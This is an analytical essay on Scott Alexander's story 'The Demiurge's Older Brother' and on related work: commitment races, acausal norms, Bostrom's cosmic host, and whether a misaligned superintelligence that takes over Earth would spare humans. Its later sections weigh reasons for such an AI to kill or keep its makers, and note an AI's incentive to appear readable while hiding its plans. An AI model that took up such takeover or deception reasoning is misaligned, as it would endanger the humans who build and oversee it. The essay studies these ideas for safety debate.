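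The outcome depends on the order in which agents learn of each other's commitments, which need not match clock time. 9-tsiak simulates Older Brother before deciding how to treat threats, so Older Brother's commitment is already in place when 9-tsiak starts to consider its own, and 9-tsiak loses the chance to commit first. It then binds itself permanently within moments of waking, when it knows very little.

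In Kokotajlo's example of how such haste could end badly, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies severely, but they define a fair demand slightly differently. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war. The promise to spare precursors could fail in the same way. Older Brother counts a single radio signal as a violation, while another superintelligence might consider a discreet probe harmless. If each has vowed to destroy violators as it defines them, they could go to war even though both want to protect young species.

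*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a reply from April 2025, proposes that each side commit to a fair demand before simulating the other, and punish excessive demands in proportion to the excess. If each side claims 51 percent of a pie, the suggested rule leaves both with 47 percent, so a small disagreement does not become a disaster. Within days, its author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could safely exempt opponents that had committed to an ultimatum without knowing about the exemption, since yielding to them would not have encouraged the ultimatum. But if agents reason this way, blind ultimatums become advantageous and the race resumes.

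The Center on Long-Term Risk is still working on the problem. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, covers changes to how agents bargain that would leave every party better off if all adopted the same change. The superintelligences in the story, for instance, might agree to fine violators instead of destroying them, which would waste less when two definitions clash.

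### Opposing threats

Seth, another commenter, pointed out that the argument can also support the opposite demand. Suppose a species sees nearby stars go out, founds a religion in response, and builds a superintelligence that shares its new values. That superintelligence would not exist without the interference, so by Older Brother's reasoning, it could threaten anyone who would have left its makers alone.

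The natural reply to Seth's objection is that different possible superintelligences would want conflicting kinds of interference. One needs its makers to see dying stars, another needs them to hear a radio message, and 9-tsiak can't satisfy both. Leaving a species alone is a single policy that many of them could agree on. But it also favours some possible superintelligences over others, so this reply only partly answers the objection.

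A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let *c* be the cost of sparing precursor civilizations and *L* the loss if a stronger agent destroys 9-tsiak. Let *q*₁ be the chance of meeting a stronger agent that punishes destroying precursors, and *q*₂ the chance of meeting one that punishes sparing them. Destroying them has an expected cost of *q*₁*L*, and sparing them costs *c* + *q*₂*L*. 9-tsiak should spare them when

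(*q*₁ − *q*₂)*L* > *c*.

Suppose sparing these species reduces what 9-tsiak can achieve by 1 percent, and its own destruction would reduce it by 100 percent. If *q*₁ is 5 percent and *q*₂ is 2 percent, sparing them prevents an expected loss of 3 percent, so it is the better policy. If *q*₂ is 4.5 percent, sparing them prevents an expected loss of only 0.5 percent, and 9-tsiak should destroy them.

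Sparing these species may require 9-tsiak to give up well over 1 percent. Older Brother wants it to keep out of every system with even "the potential to form a sentient species", and it must later share with any superintelligence the spared species build. rahien.din warned that after millions of such compromises, very little of 9-tsiak's original goal might be left.

The calculation resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that the infinite reward for believing in God outweighs any finite cost of belief. Critics answer that another possible god might punish that belief. If *L* were infinite, *c* would not matter and the smallest difference between *q*₁ and *q*₂ would decide the question. For 9-tsiak, *L* is probably finite, so it needs evidence of a real difference. The best candidate for such evidence is that every superintelligence had makers who survived long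 enough to build it, which gives updateless superintelligences a shared reason to punish the destroyers.

suntzuanime's proposal to murder every younger superintelligence and precursor civilization affects the calculation differently. The argument was that an agent with this policy who has not already been murdered must be the oldest. Chevron replied that an older superintelligence might simply not have arrived yet. Surviving so far is evidence only about the region from which a rival could already have come. If such murderers exist, they kill 9-tsiak whether it spares others or not, so they add equally to the risks of both policies and give it no reason to prefer either.

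### Roko's basilisk

Several readers compared Older Brother's threat to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment named after the LessWrong user who posted it in 2010. It imagines a future superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. In both cases, a being that does not yet exist makes a threat in order to bring about its own existence, and would gain nothing by carrying out the threat later.

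Older Brother asks only for restraint, whereas the basilisk demands active help. The commenter deciusbrutus argued that the basilisk also fails unless its victims care what happens to simulated copies of themselves. This objection does not apply to Older Brother, who threatens 9-tsiak itself. But the basilisk has one advantage, as Loquat noted, because it is supposed to exist eventually. A superintelligence whose would-be makers are dead never will. Both threats have the problem that one can just as easily imagine an opposing threat, such as a superintelligence that punishes people for helping the basilisk.

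### The story as an answer to the Fermi paradox

If every superintelligence makes 9-tsiak's promise, the galaxy could be full of them and still look empty from Earth. This is a version of the zoo hypothesis, John Ball's 1973 suggestion that extraterrestrial civilizations know about humanity and deliberately avoid contact.

The usual difficulty with the zoo hypothesis is explaining how so many civilizations came to follow the same rule. One suggestion is that the first civilization in the galaxy taught it to the rest. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, tested whether each civilization's signals could reach the next civilization before it learned to receive them. If two civilizations are 10,000 light years apart and arise 4,000 years apart, the signals arrive too late. The chain of influence broke in all 30 simulations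 of a sparsely populated galaxy.

In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, Forgan (2016) counted how many separate groups civilizations would form. When civilizations lasted about 100,000 years and mostly arose within a few million years of each other, even populations of more than 1,000 civilizations formed about three groups. They formed a single group only if they all lasted much longer than a million years and arose close together in time. Superintelligences might well last that long, but there is no obvious reason they would arise at the same time.

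Alexander's story avoids this difficulty because its superintelligences don't need to communicate. Each works out the rule alone within moments of waking, so the speed of light is no obstacle. The story also gives them a selfish motive for leaving Earth alone and a reason to hide, whereas the zoo hypothesis often relies on curiosity or kindness. But it requires minds with different makers and goals to deduce the same rule, and the commenters who tried to deduce it disagreed.

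A single defector could ruin either explanation. Forgan notes that one message or spacecraft would be enough to break Earth's isolation. Suppose each superintelligence within range has an independent 1 percent chance of breaking the rule in a way that humans would notice. With 100 of them, the chance of silence is about 37 percent. With 1,000, it is about 1 in 23,000. Either explanation therefore works best when superintelligences are rare, but silence is also less surprising in that case.

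The threat of punishment might deter some defectors, and a local guardian might stop others. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) raises the possibility that Earth lies within the zone of control of just one civilization, in which case only that one has to stay quiet. 9-tsiak promises "zero information flow" into inhabited systems. Taken literally, this would include blocking the light from other superintelligences' engineering, even that of distant defectors, so the fake sky Alban sees may hide the work of more than one superintelligence. But a single guardian could hide for many reasons, and the silence would no longer be evidence of a bargain among superintelligences.

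The silence also doesn't favour the story over the possibility that nobody is there, since perfect camouflage would look the same from Earth as an empty galaxy. The only objection *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* raises to an empty galaxy is that it is uninteresting.

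## From the story to norms among superintelligences and the survival of humans

Few later writers name *The Demiurge's Older Brother*. The text of LessWrong's entry on acausal trade doesn't mention it, and neither does Alexander's 2018 post *The Hour I First Believed*, which develops the same ideas. The story already uses the term "values handshake", which people now tend to trace to the later post. The philosophers and AI researchers discussed below reason along similar lines, but nothing in their work shows that they drew on Alexander's fiction.

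### A pact across all universes

The superintelligences in the story share a universe and could one day fight, but those in *The Hour I First Believed* never can, because they are in different universes and nothing can pass between them. Alexander supposes that every logically coherent mathematical universe exists, and that each eventually comes under the control of a single superintelligence. A superintelligence with enough computing power can still work out what the simplest universes contain.

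It can then trade with their rulers. In Alexander's example, one superintelligence wants to protect sentient beings and another wants paperclips. The paperclip maximizer spares a small civilization in its own universe, and in return the other turns an uninhabited star in its universe into paperclips. Arranging every trade separately would be inefficient, so Alexander expects all superintelligences to adopt an average of their goals. They might also give weak members extra weight, because each could have been weak. The pact would then maximize the total utility of everyone willing to join, which Alexander equates with the moral law as utilitarians understand it. He published this on April Fools' Day and opens by noting that the date lets an atheist speculate about God and claim to be joking.

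Alexander gives three reasons why the pact's members would care about species that have not built a superintelligence. Some members had altruistic makers and inherited their values. A species might later build a superintelligence that joins the pact on condition that the others have treated its makers kindly. And mortals who do what the members want might earn provisional membership.

The second reason resembles Older Brother's demand, but the motive is different. Older Brother wants its makers alive because it cannot exist without them, while the superintelligence in the later post is fond of its makers, which a machine built to maximize A need not be. Older Brother also threatens destruction, but a superintelligence in another universe cannot destroy anyone here, so it can only refuse to trade.

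Issawiki's page on *The Hour I First Believed* calls it plausible that many superintelligences will follow some universal law, but predicts that the law will look mostly alien to humans. If most civilizations fail to give their machines the goals they meant to, most members of the pact will have unintended goals, and the pact will reflect those goals.

It also matters who counts as a member. If each mind had one vote, a superintelligence that turned itself into 99 copies would hold 99 percent of the votes in a pact with one that didn't copy itself. If each universe had one vote instead, the pact would no longer maximize everyone's utility, so it would no longer match the moral law Alexander has in mind. Some superintelligences may also never join, because one that starts out as a causal reasoner may improve itself many times without becoming updateless. The pact could not then influence how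 it treats the inhabitants of its universe.

### Does the pact need simulations?

In *Universes Out of Sync*, Heinen (2022) argues that trade between universes is impossible whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. Heinen counts a perfect simulation of a universe as real because it would have all the qualities of a real one. Real universes cannot communicate, so a superintelligence could not observe the universe it was simulating.

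This does not follow. Alexander rules out signals between separate universes, but a machine that inspects its own simulation receives a signal only from its own hardware. Heinen's better point is that whatever the machine sees will change what it does next. To predict its partner, the machine must therefore predict a mind that is watching the machine watch it, and so on without end.

Heinen argues that if the simulations are imperfect, small errors will grow until each copy no longer matches its original, and neither side will be able to tell. Simple minds also could not simulate complex ones fast enough. The traders would need to agree on a limit to their complexity, but they could reach that agreement only by trading. These problems are serious for anyone trying to track a whole universe from moment to moment, but they matter less for predicting a single decision. The driver in Parfit's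 hitchhiker, for example, needs to be right only slightly more than half the time.

Heinen's last objection is that consciousness may not be mathematical. That would undermine the multiverse in the 2018 post, but 9-tsiak and its rivals live in an ordinary physical universe and could still bargain.

### From trades to norms

Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, avoids the endless regress by having civilizations write arguments about each other instead of running simulations. His main example is Payor's lemma, a short result in logic. To apply it to the story, let x mean "every superintelligence spares precursor civilizations", and let □x mean "x is provable". Suppose the superintelligences follow a rule that makes x true whenever they can prove that □x implies x. In symbols, the rule is □(□x → x) → x. It leads to x in six steps:

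1. If x is true, then "□x implies x" is true as well, since anything implies a true statement.
2. So anyone who can prove x can also prove that □x implies x.
3. By the rule, if it is provable that □x implies x, then x is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that □x implies x.
5. Step 4 is itself a proof that □x implies x.
6. By the rule again, x is true.

The superintelligences don't have to simulate each other, but they must all provably follow the rule. 9-tsiak cannot prove this about superintelligences whose code it has never seen.

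Critch also thinks that bargaining with one imagined partner at a time is inefficient. A civilization would do better to consider what distant civilizations value in general, since many of them might then reward it at once. It could also help decide which acausal norms they follow. These are rules that agents with no contact each keep because they expect the others to arrive at the same rules by reasoning. Critch regards moral philosophy as a rough human attempt at the same task.

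His leading candidate for such a norm is respect for boundaries. Cells have membranes, people have skin and states have borders, and outsiders should get consent before crossing them. By the same norm, aliens should get humanity's consent in some fashion before visiting Earth. 9-tsiak's promise is stricter because it forbids sending even a radio signal, so 9-tsiak has no way to ask for consent.

A reviewer commenting beneath Critch's post agrees that abstract reasoning is a better model than literal simulation, but doubts much of the rest. Human morality may reflect the peculiarities of life on Earth, and most civilizations might share some taboo that humans have never thought of, such as a hatred of logarithmic spirals. The reviewer also finds little mathematical support for the importance of boundaries, and points out that searching for proofs is intractable in practice. Humans might not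 qualify for protection either, because other civilizations could consider them too primitive to count or object to how they treat animals.

Critch strongly suspects that acausal norms are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what humans would owe to such a community if it already exists. He uses "cosmic host" for the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation that contains Earth, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, because there are several independent ways one could exist. For example, the universe may be infinite or one of many.

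The host could influence places it cannot reach. Suppose one member predicts how humans will behave and treats a second member accordingly. The second member then has an interest in how humans behave, and humans who care about what either member does have a reason to take the second member's wishes into account. The members might settle on common norms through such links, or because advanced civilizations come to want similar things. Bostrom argues that humans would have moral and prudential reasons to respect these norms, and to build a superintelligence that respects them too.

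Like 9-tsiak, humanity is a newcomer that should consider its elders before it acts. 9-tsiak expects to be treated as an equal, but Bostrom doesn't promise humanity equal treatment. Votes might be allotted per person, per civilization or per joule of energy, and older civilizations might get more votes. He thinks newcomers should not insist on whichever scheme they find fairest.

Bostrom also considers which new superintelligences the host would welcome. It might prefer one that is easy to satisfy. Human values appear to be easy to satisfy, since most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred. If AIs with unintended goals tend to be greedy and to want different things from each other, the host may hope that humans solve the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI the goals its makers intend. But if such AIs all end up with the same goal, and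 they make up most of the host, it may hope that humans fail.

The case for following cosmic norms needs five assumptions, each of which depends on the earlier ones. Advanced civilizations must be rational in a way that makes them predictable. Some must be able to coordinate over vast distances. They must have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Those preferences must give outsiders a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover those preferences. If each assumption has an 80 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. At 50 percent each, the chance is about 3 percent.

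Coordination without contact is probably the weakest of these, because minds with different origins may not share a decision theory. If one member of the host can impose its will with almost no effort, its rules are commands rather than norms. Obeying them might still be prudent for humans, but they would have less moral reason to do so.

### Why an AI might spare its own makers

None of this yet protects humans from a machine that they build themselves. 9-tsiak's promise is meant to let other superintelligences come into existence, and the death of its makers would not threaten an AI that already exists. The promise could be extended to humans because they might build a second superintelligence, but that possibility also gives the first one a motive to kill them.

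What is missing is a reason to think that others will judge an AI by how it treated its makers. Suppose a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals are not those its makers intended, takes control of Earth. It may expect to meet alien superintelligences eventually. Some of them may be loyal to their own makers, and may attack or shun a machine that exterminated the species that built it. Killing humans is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares them can change its mind. The strength of this argument depends on how the AI makes decisions:

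| Decision theory | Reason to spare humans | Reason to kill them |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Sparing them may prevent retaliation or win allies | Nobody is likely to find out or to care |
| Evidential (choose the act that would be the best news) | Restraint is a sign of an AI that others will accept | Ruthlessness is a sign of an AI that survives |
| Updateless | Similar AIs will adopt the same policy, and restrained AIs may be better neighbours | What other AIs do to their makers may not affect its goal |

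Defenders of the argument consider the updateless case the strongest. But a paperclip maximizer gets no extra paperclips when a distant AI spares its own makers. The maximizer benefits only if the same policy also makes the distant AI more willing to share with it.

Another weakness, which defenders admit, is that nobody can easily check on the welfare of a distant species. An AI might kill its makers and fake the evidence, or keep them alive in misery and make them appear happy. If observers expect this, they will ignore the evidence, and the AI has no reason to produce any. If sparing humans takes very few resources, it also shows little about an AI's character, much as a small donation shows little about a billionaire's. And if superintelligences can inspect each other's minds, they can judge each other without checking how they treat their makers.

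### What humans can offer

Nate Soares argued in 2022 that people who expect decision theory to save humanity have misunderstood it. An updateless agent cooperates when the other side's behaviour depends on its own, not out of goodwill. In Newcomb's problem, it would take both boxes if the predictor filled them regardless of what the player was like.

Soares thinks humans are like such a predictor. They might release an AI in the hope that it will give them half the universe, but they cannot tell an AI that will honour the deal from one that will break it. They are like the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, if that driver could not detect lies.

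An AI might try to make its mind readable so that humans could trust it, but it would have an even stronger incentive to appear readable while hiding its real plans. People who could detect the deception would understand AI well enough to build one that wanted to help them, so they would not need the bargain.

Threats don't work any better. Humans might vow that if they ever regain power, they will create many copies of the AI and make them suffer for its betrayal. Soares replies that the AI would refuse to give in, for the same reason that an updateless agent refuses to pay a blackmailer.

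He does accept that outside help is possible. An AI might store scans of human brains in case it meets aliens who will trade for them. But he regards this as relying on the compassion of aliens after humanity has lost everything.

### Insurance and simulated AIs

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) answers Soares with the idea that surviving civilizations could simulate misaligned AIs and reward those that spare their makers. A real AI that cannot tell whether it is in a simulation might then spare its makers too. Rolf Nelson raised this idea on a message board in 2007, and Bostrom calls it anthropic capture in his book *Superintelligence*.

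In a simple version from the discussion that followed, an AI must decide whether to give up one planet. If it does, it gets ten planets in the real world if it is in a simulation, but simply loses the planet if it is already in the real world. Giving up the planet is the better bet when the chance of being in a simulation is above one in eleven.

Critics of the scheme argue that the simulators do not know which AIs really exist, so they must spread their efforts over every AI that might. *N* bits of uncertainty reduce the odds that any particular AI is in a simulation by a factor of about 2^*N*. Starting from even odds, the ten-planet reward is still worth taking with three bits of uncertainty (odds of 1 to 8) but not with four (1 to 16). Defenders reply that the simulated AIs need not match the real ones, provided that neither kind can tell which it is. The two sides did not settle whether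 an AI could work this out from the details of its own design.

The same scheme works as mutual insurance without simulations. Surviving civilizations would trade with misaligned AIs in other universes, or in other branches of a quantum multiverse, so that those AIs leave something for the species that built them. In exchange, they could make paperclips at home for a paperclip maximizer, for example. Suppose that one civilization in a thousand survives, that each survivor spends a millionth of its resources on this, and that distance and other inefficiencies reduce the return by a factor of a thousand. Each doomed species would then get about a trillionth of its universe. Soares puts a star system at very roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, so this would be around a trillion star systems.

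Humans could receive far less if failures are correlated. Nearly all species that look as unprepared as humanity may fail, leaving few survivors to trade on behalf of the rest. Soares gives an extreme example in which success takes 75 lucky quantum coin tosses. The surviving branches would then have so little weight that trading away all their matter would barely secure one star for the other branches. Misaligned AIs may also get better offers from others, and well-meaning aliens may bargain for a future that humans would not want.

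One participant answered that updateless agents would insure each other before learning who had failed. They would use the odds as they looked beforehand, perhaps 15 percent, instead of the tiny figure Soares calculates afterwards. The participant guessed that if nothing simpler saves humanity from a misaligned AI, some insurance trade has a 30 percent chance of doing so. But the guess depends on misaligned AIs being updateless, which they may not be.

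### The price of restraint

An AI might give up very little by sparing humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates that Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit. To let that light through, an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to keep a gap in them that followed Earth around its orbit. If it left a whole ring open instead, it would give up about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sunlight, nearly 100,000 times as much.

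These figures can be put into the rule for sparing precursor civilizations, (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*L* > *c*. Suppose that the AI gives up only sunlight by sparing humans, and that it would lose everything if it offended a stronger agent. It should then spare humans if its probability of meeting an agent that punishes killing them exceeds its probability of meeting one that punishes sparing them by at least one in two billion. With an open ring, the required difference is about one in 23,000.

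Mercy would require an AI to give up only a little sunlight, but the AI would still need to think a simulator was more likely to reward mercy than to reward pursuing its goal as efficiently as possible. If it found the two equally likely, it would have no reason to give up any sunlight.

Besides giving up some sunlight, a superintelligence that spared humans would give up useful matter on Earth and risk humans building a rival. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that killing people sounds much easier than monitoring them closely enough to stop them. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that humans would have no way to punish a superintelligence for breaking its word.

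Other writers reach more hopeful conclusions without acausal reasoning. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses a simple economic model to argue that, under "surprisingly weak conditions", a greedy superintelligence would stop short of taking everything. Part of the argument is that a ruler with a lasting stake in what its subjects produce gains by leaving them enough to keep producing. This protects humans only while their output is worth more to the AI than the resources they use. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* relies instead on AIs caring slightly about human welfare, which could be enough to keep humanity alive but without power over its future.

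Even an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might kill most people while taking over. One reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50 percent than to 99 percent. An AI that wanted only to show aliens that the species that built it had survived could do so by keeping a small fraction of today's people alive.
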